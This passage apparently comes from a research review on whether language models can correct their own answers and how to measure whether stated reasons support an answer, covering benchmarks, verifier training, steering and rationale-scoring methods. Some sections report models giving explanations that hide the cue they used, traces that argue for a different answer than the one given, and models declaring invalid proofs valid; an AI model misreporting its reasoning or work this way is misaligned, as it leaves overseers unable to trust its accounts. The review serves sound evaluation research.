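In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench and reported much better results. They applied a range of correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven tests of commonsense, mathematics and programming. Averaged over their models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5 to 91.7 per cent on GSM8K, from 75.1 to 81.8 on MATH's competition problems, and from 18.6 to 40.7 on GPQA. Reflexion without its outside signal lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six tests.

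The GPQA gain may overstate how much the models' answers improved. GPQA questions normally have four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent, yet the models' first answers averaged 18.6 per cent and those of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model only 9.9. Many first answers must have failed for some reason other than ignorance, perhaps because the scoring did not recognise them. If so, a second pass that only stated the same answer more clearly would count as a correction. The study also compares the methods only with a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt, not with a vote among several answers using the same amount of compute.

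CorrectBench gives correction and subversion rates for Chain-of-Verification, a method that uses no outside information. The model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them and then revises. On three hard tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this method to correct 40.8 per cent of wrong answers, but it also made 7.5 per cent of right answers wrong. By the accounting formula for corrections and subversions, those rates would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 84 per cent. The rates differ by test. If they hold for Claude's own first answers, the method adds about 19 points on GPQA, where Claude starts at 32 per cent, and almost nothing on AQUA and HotpotQA, where it starts at 81 and 88 per cent. They may not hold exactly, because Tie and colleagues took the answers to be corrected from several models.

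In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected revision to work. They tested five models, from Mistral Large to Gemini Pro, on logic formulas, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), multiple-choice questions from the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games. Revision improved scores on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. The clearest gains were on the logic formulas, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors.

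*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) covered more models and got a more mixed result. It tested 29 open models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause (questions about whether stated correlations justify a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Some of the largest gains in this study are suspect for the same reason as those on GPQA. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17 to 43 per cent on GSM8K, but the same model scores 82 per cent on its first try in CorrectBench and 74 in Choi and colleagues' tests. The low starting score probably comes from the set-up. One of the GSM8K runs that Zhang rechecked capped answers at 256 tokens, and in another, half of the first reasoning traces hit the limit before finishing. A second pass then lets the model finish its work.

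The table compares some of the more credible cases. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are in points. The first five rows give rates computed from the shares of all questions that Stav and colleagues report, and the other three rows come from Zhang.

| Task and model | First answers right | Correction rate | Subversion rate | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
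| Logic formulas, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 50 | 6 | 89 | +30.3 |
| Logic formulas, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 68 | 0.5 | 99 | +14.1 |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 12 | 77 | 14 | +2.5 |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 16 | 27 | 37 | +1.2 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34 | −0.5 |
| Corr2Cause, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.6 | 40 | 3 | 92 | +11.2 |
| BoolQ, OLMo-3.1-32B | 85.8 | 21 | 1.4 | 94 | +1.7 |
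| BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B | 89.3 | 35 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |

Keeping the first answer is better whenever the model scores above its break-even accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B corrects a larger share of its errors than OLMo does, but its accuracy still falls because it has few errors to correct and changes right answers to wrong ones almost four times as often. On HLE, Claude Haiku lost 77 per cent of its right answers, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few to lose. This looks more like sampling a new answer than correcting the old one, and nothing suggests that its reasons improved.

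The wording of the request also affects how often models correct wrong answers and abandon right ones. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and tried five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. The more forceful requests to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

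A system could also decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict, from features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only where the classifier predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0. On Corr2Cause, always revising raised a Qwen coding model's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but revising only where its classifier predicted a benefit gave no improvement. Zhang calls these results exploratory, since it's unclear whether every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

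Some of the revisions on Corr2Cause included no written reasons because the prompt asked for only a yes or no. The coding model's gain of nearly 28 points therefore can't show that stated reasons improved. The prompt also told the model not to rely on world knowledge, which is good advice for this task and could go into a first prompt. Without a comparison to a first prompt that includes this advice, or to a vote using equal compute, the result is weak evidence for critique.

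### When checking is easier than solving

The logic formulas show why some tasks suit self-critique. Each formula is a list of clauses, and the model must set every variable to true or false so that every clause holds, which is called the satisfiability problem (SAT). Suppose the clauses are "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "not $x_1$, or $x_3$", and "not $x_2$, or not $x_3$", and the model sets all three variables to true. The first two clauses hold and the last one fails. If the model changes $x_2$ to false, all three hold.

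The check is useful on this task for three reasons. The check is short, since the model reads each clause once, while a search through the settings of 20 variables could involve a million combinations. It also gives a definite result, so a model that checks carefully has no reason to give up a right answer, and the subversion rates on SAT were very low. Finally, a failed clause shows which variables are involved, so the check locates the error, which Tyen and colleagues found so hard for models to do.

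In SAT, a right answer also always comes with good support, because an assignment that satisfies every clause is a complete proof that the formula can be satisfied, and anyone can verify it. So when Mistral Large went from 35 to 65 per cent, its answers were better supported. It's less certain that the critique step caused the improvement, because the review prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one and the first prompt didn't. Telling the model to check before answering might have achieved much of the gain in a single call.

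The question about Tolkien's birthplace, by contrast, contains nothing to check the answer "Oxford" against. The same is often true of HLE questions. Arithmetic word problems fall in between, because checking a sum carefully takes nearly as long as redoing it.

Stav and colleagues tested this idea on the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. They had two strong models rate how easy each kind is to check and how much reasoning it takes. Both ratings correlated with the gain from revision (0.65 for ease of checking, 0.54 for reasoning). Film recommendations, rated low on both, lost 4.3 points. But the correlation is loose. Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, gained the most, 16.2 points, even though the raters had placed them below the middle for ease of checking.

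Self-critique doesn't always improve answers, even when they are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and checking an answer takes seconds. Wan and colleagues gave several models one round of Self-Refine on this game without labels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17 to 34 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 39 to 26 and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 85 to 52. Over five tasks, Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's average from 69 to 61 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 73 to 70. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little incentive to tune Self-Refine. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 wasn't using the easy check available in the Game of 24, since it changed 38 per cent of all its answers from right to wrong.

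Wan and colleagues' own method skips the critique. The model restates the problem as a general template, with its variables and constraints, and then solves it again. Without outside information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 39 to 88 per cent on the Game of 24 and from 55 to 100 per cent on sorting words. Stating the constraints more clearly may well lead to sounder reasoning, but they scored only the final answers, so we don't know whether the reasoning improved.

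### Training a model to revise

Prompting a model to revise its answers does not improve its skill at revision. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was an early attempt to teach that skill. In its method, SCoRe, the model practises revising its own first attempts and learns from rewards. On MATH, its second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, which the paper calls the first significantly positive gain of this kind.

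Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The base model fixed 9.5 per cent of its wrong answers and SCoRe fixed 14.5 per cent, while the figure for right answers made wrong fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent. The figures for answers fixed and answers made wrong may use different denominators, so the accounting formula shouldn't combine them.

One comparison supports the distinction between finding errors and repairing them. A simpler method than SCoRe trained a model on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers. It worked nearly as well as SCoRe at repairing a given faulty program, but it made the model worse at correcting its own work. Practice on mistakes it didn't make apparently doesn't teach a model to recognise its own. The results are all accuracies, so they show that the model decides better when to change an answer, but not whether its rationales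 improved.

### Checks inside reasoning models

Reasoning models already get much of this training. Developers reward them for correct final answers, and the models learn to write long traces in which they try an approach, stop at "Wait" and go back. Such a model has already done several rounds of self-critique before it answers, which may be why prompting it for another adds so little. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3, which the benchmark counts as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tests.

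In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these checks catch errors. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution, including an error such as 3 + 4 = 6, placed that opening at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They scored the conclusion of the reasoning trace separately from the final answer. They did this for Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output).

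The distilled models corrected the slip in the trace less than 6 per cent of the time on GSM8K problems. But in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, they gave the right final answer after the trace had ended on a wrong result. In one example, the trace ends with 20 dollars, but the model gives the correct answer, 18. Qwen3-4B corrected the slip in the trace more often, in 43 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 82 per cent on MATH. It gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 20 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 11 per cent on MATH.

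The pattern persisted on new, unpublished problems, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation. It also persisted when the experimenters hid the question and gave the model only the faulty trace, which makes it less likely that the model simply solved the problem again. However, a trace usually repeats the numbers in the question, so the model could still have reworked the problem from those.

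Either way, the silent recoveries clearly improve the answer without improving the reasons in the trace. The answer doesn't depend on the trace's conclusion. The final response may contain correct new working, but somebody who audits the trace would find an argument for 20 dollars, not for the answer given. Qian saw the reverse in debates over survey questions, where models rewrote their reasons and kept their answers.

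When the models reached a wrong conclusion without interference (a natural error), they almost always repeated it. Phan and colleagues report recovery rates of under 2 per cent, but these are shares of all questions. As a share of wrong conclusions, the rates are between 5 and 11 per cent on GSM8K and between zero and 9 per cent on MATH. The model would hardly ever make an inserted error like 3 + 4 = 6 itself, so the error conflicts with what it has learned. There is no such conflict with a natural error, because it comes from what the model has learned, correctly or not.

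In the same study, Phan and colleagues tried to strengthen the mechanism directly. A model's internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations over answers in which the model silently recovered from a slip, subtracted the average over ordinary correct answers, and called the difference the critique vector. They then added this vector while the model ran, a technique known as steering. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K problems with inserted slips from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, while subtracting the vector lowered it to just over 50. With the vector added, the models also located about 5 per cent more errors in a set of olympiad-level solutions, though Qwen3-4B sometimes rejected correct steps.

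Detecting wrong steps more reliably is closer to improving a model's reasons than scoring higher is. But steering helped little on ordinary problems, changing most scores on GSM8K and MATH by no more than about a point. The two AIME competition sets have only 30 questions each, so a rise of 3.3 points is one more correct answer. The one larger gain, from 57.7 to 62.9 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, starts from a baseline that is hard to explain, since the same paper elsewhere gives this model 96 per cent on GSM8K.

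### Verifiers that score the proof

Training on final answers, like scoring them, gives full credit to a correct number reached through faulty logic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and then declare them valid. Their system instead learns from a score for the proof itself, and is the clearest example so far of self-critique aimed at the reasons for an answer.

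They began by training a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps earns 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one earns 0. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs on this scale, and the verifier's reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is its own score and $s$ is the expert's.

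A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0 and justifying it with faults that don't exist, so the problem of right answers with wrong reasons recurs in the verifier. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, again on expert judgements, to check whether the faults named are real and justify the score, and multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, an unusual case of reasons improving without the answers improving. Because the meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

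The proof writer came next. Before this stage, a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward pays for honest assessment as well as for a good proof:

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

as long as the output follows the required format. $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, which also serves as $s$, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the writer's self-analysis. Suppose the proof is fatally flawed. A writer who claims a perfect score earns nothing. One who admits the failure and names the real flaws earns 0.24. Since a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, the best plan is to find the flaws and fix them before finishing.

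As the writer improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs harder examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof counted as correct if no run found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. This process replaced all human labelling in the last two training rounds. In spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof whose error the verifier missed in every run would enter its training data labelled as correct.

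On the hardest problems, the finished model works alone, both writing and criticising the proofs. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times before the first revision. It then rewrites the best proofs to address the faults it found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians judged that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

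These grades directly measure how well a proof supports its conclusion, because the grader checks whether each step is justified. They don't show how much revising, choosing the best of many attempts and using more computation each contributed, because the search combines all three. A smaller experiment varied only the number of revisions, and scores rose as the model made more, up to seven. The system's own verifier graded the proofs in that experiment and had also supplied the training reward, so some of the rise could come from revisions that fit the verifier's grading tendencies without making the proofs sounder.

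This critique relies on information from experts who labelled proofs during training, although the model receives nothing new when it reviews a proof. Its judgement also seems reliable when its proofs fall short. On the competition problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified the genuine flaws in its own proofs.

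## How to measure whether reasons support an answer

Mathematicians could grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs directly, because a complete proof establishes its conclusion and any gap is an error. Most answers rely on sources, plausible inferences and unstated steps, so their support is harder to measure. Researchers check whether cited sources back the claims, whether each step follows from earlier ones, whether the answer depends on the reasons, whether wrong answers come with equally convincing reasons, and how many alternative answers the reasons rule out. The same reasons can do well on one test and badly on another.

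### Checking claims against their sources

When an answer cites sources, a grader can read each cited passage and ask whether it entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages entail. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this. For claims $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with $C_i$ the set of passages cited for $s_i$,

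$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(C_i \text{ entails } s_i), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{c \in C_i} u(c, s_i)}{\sum_i |C_i|}.$$

A claim with no citation counts as zero in the recall. The term $u(c, s_i)$ is 1 if $C_i$ entails the claim and either passage $c$ entails it alone or the other passages do not entail it without $c$. The claim "Tolkien's birthplace lies in South Africa" may need both a biography and an atlas, in which case each counts as a useful citation.

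Suppose an answer makes four claims. It cites a biography and a review of *The Hobbit* for Tolkien's birth in Bloemfontein, the same two sources for his move to England at the age of three, an atlas for Bloemfontein's location, and nothing for his father's job at a bank. The biography and the atlas support the claims they are cited for, but the review mentions none of this. Three of the four claims are supported by a citation, so recall is 75 per cent. Three of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 60 per cent.

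The grader is usually a language model, and it may be too lenient. In Zhang and Wu's fixed-answer experiment, the model that checked outputs against the passages was far more reliable when it rejected an output than when it accepted one. If other graders behave like this, high citation scores deserve less trust than low ones.

Even with a perfect grader, a response can score well on both measures when its sources are wrong or when its claims are well sourced but irrelevant to its answer. For example, a response that answers "South Africa" could score 100 per cent on both if it gave as its reasons the well-sourced claims that *The Hobbit* appeared in 1937 and that South Africa borders Namibia.

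### Checking each step against earlier ones

The method that Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* looks at the links between claims and needs no model answer to compare with. It splits a rationale into segments, and a language model labels how sets of earlier segments bear on each later one:

- **Entailment:** the earlier segments make the later one certain.
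- **Implied:** they make it plausible without settling it.
- **Neutral:** they don't say enough either way.
- **Contradiction:** they conflict with it.

Only the first two labels count as support, and an implied link counts only when its premises are nearby in the text. A search program then works backwards from each segment. The segment is "supported" if it has at least one set of supporting premises that all trace back to the question or the material supplied with it. If it has supporting premises but no such set, it is "unsupported", and if it has no supporting premises, it is an "orphan". Contradicted segments also fail.

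Suppose a model gives the rationale "His birthplace was Bloemfontein. Bloemfontein lies in South Africa. So the answer is South Africa." If the prompt contained only the question, a strict labeller would mark the first two sentences as orphans, because they come from the model's memory, and the conclusion would be unsupported. If the prompt also contained a biography and an atlas entry, all three sentences would pass. The method therefore suits questions that come with their evidence. However, if the biography wrongly named Cape Town, a rationale built on that error would also pass. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't certify facts.

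They tested the method on 305 segments from model-written advice on 40 real cases in children's urology. Two physicians had marked each segment as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partly true, and only the correct ones counted as sound. In one case, the model's advice described a mild varicocele (enlarged veins around the testicle) and a narrowed urethral opening, then recommended reassurance without further imaging. The physician wanted an assessment of the urine stream and follow-up scans. The method accepted the observation about the varicocele but marked the recommendation as unsupported.

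The main score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, so a grader that accepts everything scores zero. Four open models scored between 8 and 37 per cent when they judged the segments directly, and between 55 and 58 per cent when they only labelled links and the search decided the verdict. On olympiad mathematics, the method helped two of the models and slightly hurt the other two.

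A score of 58 is still poor. The best version rejected nearly half of the segments that the physicians approved and accepted 36 per cent of those they faulted. Some of this mismatch is expected, because the physicians judged whether a segment was right for the patient, while the method tests whether it follows from the text.

### Juries of models

One grader reading a long rationale will miss errors that another would catch. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses several jurors, who separately read the problem, the numbered steps and the final answer. Each lists the defects it finds, with the step, the severity and a quotation as evidence. One olympiad solution, for instance, included the claim that every root of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. A juror pointed out that in the simplest case the polynomial is $(r-1)(r+2)$, which has the root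 $-2$, and called the defect fatal because the rest of that case relied on the claim. Then either the jurors debate the defects under a moderator that sees only their discussion, or another model merges the lists.

Hard2Verify is a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which human annotators marked the wrong steps. A jury of five small and medium open models scored a balanced F1 of 80.8 on this set, while the best of the five scored 65.4 alone. A jury of three runs of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone, and adding it to a jury raised that by only half a point. Scores were much lower on DeltaBench, which covers long reasoning in science, code and general subjects, where the three-run jury scored 61.5.

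Most of the gain came from combining the lists that jurors made separately. Deliberation beat the combined list in four juries and lost to it in two. Requiring a majority of jurors to name exactly the same step did far worse, because a majority seldom did. The scoring checks only whether the jury named the right steps, so a juror could get credit for naming a faulty step even if they were mistaken about what was wrong with it.

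Wang and colleagues then used a jury of four open models to look for defects in 1,920 solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, all written by the model Nemotron-3-Super. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, of which 2.31 were fatal. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.99, of which 0.17 were fatal. Defects were concentrated in some of the solutions. The jury flagged at least one defect of more than neutral severity in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with right answers, about a third, and in 372 of the 384 with wrong answers.

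The estimate of about one defect per right answer is this study's clearest sign that right answers can come with bad reasons, but it comes from a jury and covers one model on 30 problems. On Hard2Verify, annotators found no error in about a fifth of the steps that a similar jury flagged. The share of false alarms could be larger in solutions with few real errors. The contrast between right and wrong answers may also be exaggerated, since a juror that can solve the problem can tell which answers are wrong and may search those solutions harder for defects.

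A second test gives some evidence that the descriptions of defects are useful. Nemotron retried the 877 flagged solutions, once with only the locations of the defects and once with the jury's diagnosis and severity ratings as well. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 57.6 per cent to 71.2 per cent with locations and 76.2 per cent with diagnoses. With diagnoses it also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, 18 instead of 27. However, a diagnosis from another model may also have helped by revealing part of the solution.

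### Whether the answer depends on the reasons

To test whether answers depend on the rationale, an experimenter alters, truncates or removes it, has the model answer from what is left, and counts the answers that change. The baseline is the number that change when the rationale is paraphrased without changing its meaning. If swapping a key fact changes 40 answers in 100 and paraphrasing changes 10, the content of the reasons accounts for about 30. It also matters what the new answer is. If replacing Bloemfontein with Cairo changes the answer from South Africa to Egypt, the model probably followed the reason. If the answer becomes the United Kingdom, the edit may only have made the answer less stable.

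In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler, and found that the models' reliance on it varied widely between tasks. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) cite both studies as evidence that written reasoning can differ from the process that produces an answer. They cite Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) for similar failures outside such controlled tests.

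The problem persists in newer models. The distilled reasoning models that Phan and colleagues studied often gave right answers that didn't depend on the conclusions of their reasoning traces. In Zhang and Wu's experiment, most false rationales left the answer unchanged.

Ovalle and colleagues use a check that doesn't require a second answer from the model. They delete the final answer from the rationale and ask a reader which option the rest supports, allowing "inconclusive" as a reply. If the reader picks Egypt but the model answered South Africa, the answer probably didn't come from the stated reasons. A match is much weaker evidence that the answer did come from them, since the model could have chosen its answer first and then written a case for it.

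They applied this to more than 66,000 answers by six models to questions about history, politics and general facts. In English, 0.9 to 3.1 per cent of rationales failed to support the model's answer, compared with 8.5 to 13.3 per cent in Korean. For the model with the highest Korean rate, the rationales failed to support 28 per cent of its wrong answers in Korean, which implies that they failed to support about 9 per cent of its right ones.

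The small human study supports only limited confidence in these rates. Two people chose the same option 80 per cent of the time. The automatic reader that produced the large-scale results matched the people's agreed choice in 15 of 24 cases, so its error rate could well be larger than the rates it was used to measure. The researchers also translated the Korean rationales into English before grading, and a bad translation could make a sound argument look inconclusive.

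Readers can judge whether the stated reasons support an answer, but they can't tell from the text whether the answer depends on those reasons, because that concerns how the model produced it. Testing dependence requires an experiment, such as inserting an error into the reasons and checking whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasons, because it may have detected and corrected the error. If the model follows the corrupted reasons, its answer depends on them but is poorly supported.

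A related test is to change the evidence and see whether the rationale changes to match. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with judge models, which compare two responses and write a rationale for preferring one. They edited one response so that an important fact about it changed. Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment 64.5 per cent of the time and repeated a claim that was no longer true 34.0 per cent of the time. After further training that rewarded better rationales, the figures were 88.9 and 11.1 per cent. The rationales became more responsive to the facts, but as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the judge used them to reach its verdict.

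### How often wrong answers convince

A procedure that produces a convincing case for everything gives nobody a reason to believe anything. Its discrimination is how much more often it convinces when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{convinces} \mid \text{right answer})}{P(\text{convinces} \mid \text{wrong answer})}, \qquad \text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \text{LR}.$$

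Suppose a procedure makes a convincing case for 90 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Given 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it makes a convincing case for 45 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. A convincing case should therefore raise confidence in an answer from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent (45 out of 75). Failure to make a convincing case is stronger evidence here, because it occurs for 5 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and so should lower confidence to 20 per cent.

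Those rates are close to what a recent model achieved as a grader. We can compute the ratio for individual segments from the physicians' labels in the urology study. In this table, "direct" means the model judged the segment itself, and "links" means it only labelled the links for the search program. Both shares are percentages.

| Grader | Sound segments accepted | Faulty segments accepted | Likelihood ratio |
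|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 95.6 | 95.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 95.0 | 79.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 81.9 | 56.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.0 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, links | 59.4 | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, links | 52.5 | 35.9 | 1.5 |

When Qwen judged segments directly, it approved faulty ones as often as sound ones, so its approval was no evidence that a segment was sound. GPT-OSS-120B with the link method has a slightly higher balanced F1 than Claude (57.7 against 56.0). Approval by either is about equally good evidence that a segment is sound, but Claude's rejection is much stronger evidence that a segment is faulty. If a segment is equally likely to be sound or faulty before grading, it has a 20 per cent chance of being sound after Claude rejects it, against 43 per cent after the link method rejects it. The choice of summary score can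 therefore reverse the ranking of two graders.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the wrong answers used to measure it. The faulty segments here were unintentional mistakes by a small model. A stronger model told to defend a false answer might get far more faulty segments accepted. Consultancy, in which the adviser must argue for the wrong side half the time, measures how well right answers can be told from wrong ones under that harder condition.

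### Right answers with deliberately wrong reasons

A grader that already has the correct answer can tell right answers from wrong ones without assessing the reasons. Pairing a correct answer with a wrong explanation prevents this. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write such pairs without indicating that the explanation was wrong. In their example, 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five after carrying the extra unit. The same model then had to classify whether the text had a correct answer with incorrect reasoning.

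Another version asked for a correct answer with incomplete reasons, such as choosing 11 as the prime among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it "isn't divisible by 2 or 3". An expert would also want to rule out other divisors. The scores below correct for chance, so 0 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement between the model as writer and the same model as judge.

| What the model had to write | Average agreement |
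|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasons | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reasons | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasons | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasons | −0.08 |

Models recognised faulty reasons more reliably when the answer was also wrong, as one would expect if the answer influences the grade. They did no better than guessing on incomplete reasons. Results for right answers with wrong reasons ranged from −0.05 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for GPT-4o.

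When the judge and writer disagree, the judge may have missed the fault or the writer may have failed to include one. Mancoridis and Hitzig used an automated verifier and some manual review to check a sample for failures to follow the instructions. They report that malformed outputs were rare and did not account for the results, which makes it less likely that the writer was the cause. Agreement doesn't prove good judgement either. In their comparison, models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes confirmed by clinicians, but this pattern did not hold between concepts within one model. A stronger test would use faults that people had planted and checked.

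### Counting coherent positions

The philosopher Gregor Betz's theory of argument offers an exact number for how far reasons support a claim. It starts from a pool of sentences, with their negations, and a list of deductive arguments that connect them. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* describes a position as the set of sentences that somebody accepts. A complete position takes a side on every sentence. It is coherent if it contains no contradiction and accepts the conclusion of every argument whose premises it accepts. The degree of justification of an answer $A$ given reasons $R$ is

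$$\text{DOJ}(A \mid R) = \frac{\text{number of complete coherent positions that accept } R \text{ and } A}{\text{number of complete coherent positions that accept } R}.$$

*Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* gives an abstract example with three sentences and two arguments, and the Tolkien question fits it exactly. The sentences are "Tolkien was born in Oxford", "Tolkien was born in Bloemfontein" and "Tolkien was born in South Africa". One argument leads from the first sentence to the negation of the third, and the other leads from the second to the third. Four of the eight ways to accept or reject the three sentences are coherent.

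| Born in Oxford | Born in Bloemfontein | Birthplace in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

With no reasons, two of the four positions accept that he was born in South Africa, so the degree of justification is 50 per cent. Learning only that he wasn't born in Oxford leaves three positions, two of which accept South Africa, and raises the degree to 67 per cent. Accepting that he was born in Bloemfontein leaves one position and raises it to 100 per cent. The measure therefore covers both partial and conclusive support, and anyone can check it by counting the positions.

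The degree of justification depends on which sentences are in the pool. Adding "born in Cape Town", with arguments that Cape Town lies in South Africa and that nobody is born in two cities, raises the degree of justification given "not Oxford" from 67 to 75 per cent, although there is no new evidence. Every position counts equally, however implausible. Like the link labels, the measure takes the premises as given, so a false report of a birth in Cape Town would completely justify "South Africa".

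Both papers use these structures in computer simulations of reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting one's judgements and principles until they fit together. These simulations don't test whether the percentages match people's judgements of how strong an argument is. To apply the measure to a model's rationale, someone would have to turn the text into sentences and arguments, and two people might do that differently.

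### Scoring soundness, coverage and decision support

Sun and colleagues built a scoring system, DECERT, that separates three ways a judge model's rationale can fail. A rationale may contain false claims, leave out what matters, or reach a verdict that its findings don't establish.

Soundness handles the false premise that the link labels let through. Each claim $j$ gets a score $g_j$ for how well the evidence supports it and a score $\ell_j$ for how well it follows from the claims before it. Its reliability is the lowest product found anywhere in the chain that leads to it:

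$$q_j = \min_{h} \; g_h \ell_h,$$

where $h$ runs over the claim itself and all its premises, premises of premises and so on. If "his birthplace was Cape Town" scores zero for evidence, the conclusion "so South Africa" scores zero too, however valid the step. The soundness score combines the weakest claims made under each criterion of the comparison.

To measure coverage, a separate model that has not seen the rationale lists up to six issues that should affect the decision. The score is the share of these issues that the rationale addresses with reliable claims, weighted by importance.

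Decision support asks whether the verdict would survive if everything the rationale leaves open went against it. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to one:

$$S_{\text{dec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \text{weight settled for the verdict} - \text{weight settled against it} - \text{weight left open}\Big).$$

For questions about science and code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. A rationale that shows only that response A is more correct scores 0.40 and leaves criteria with a combined weight of 0.60 undecided. If it also shows that A follows the instructions better, it scores 0.65. If the score is above 0.5, the verdict holds however the undecided criteria are settled. This measure is based on the worst possibility, unlike Betz's, which is based on a count of the possibilities that favour a claim.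 The formula here leaves out partial findings, which the full version expresses as ranges.

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gives about five minutes. Of two rationales for preferring A, the first identifies the conversion error, while the second describes "about 5 minutes" as factually correct and bases the preference largely on A's presentation. Both score 1.00 for decision support. The first scores 0.94 for soundness and 1.00 for coverage, and the second scores 0.23 and 0.50. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which is 0.98 for the first rationale and 0.49 for the second.

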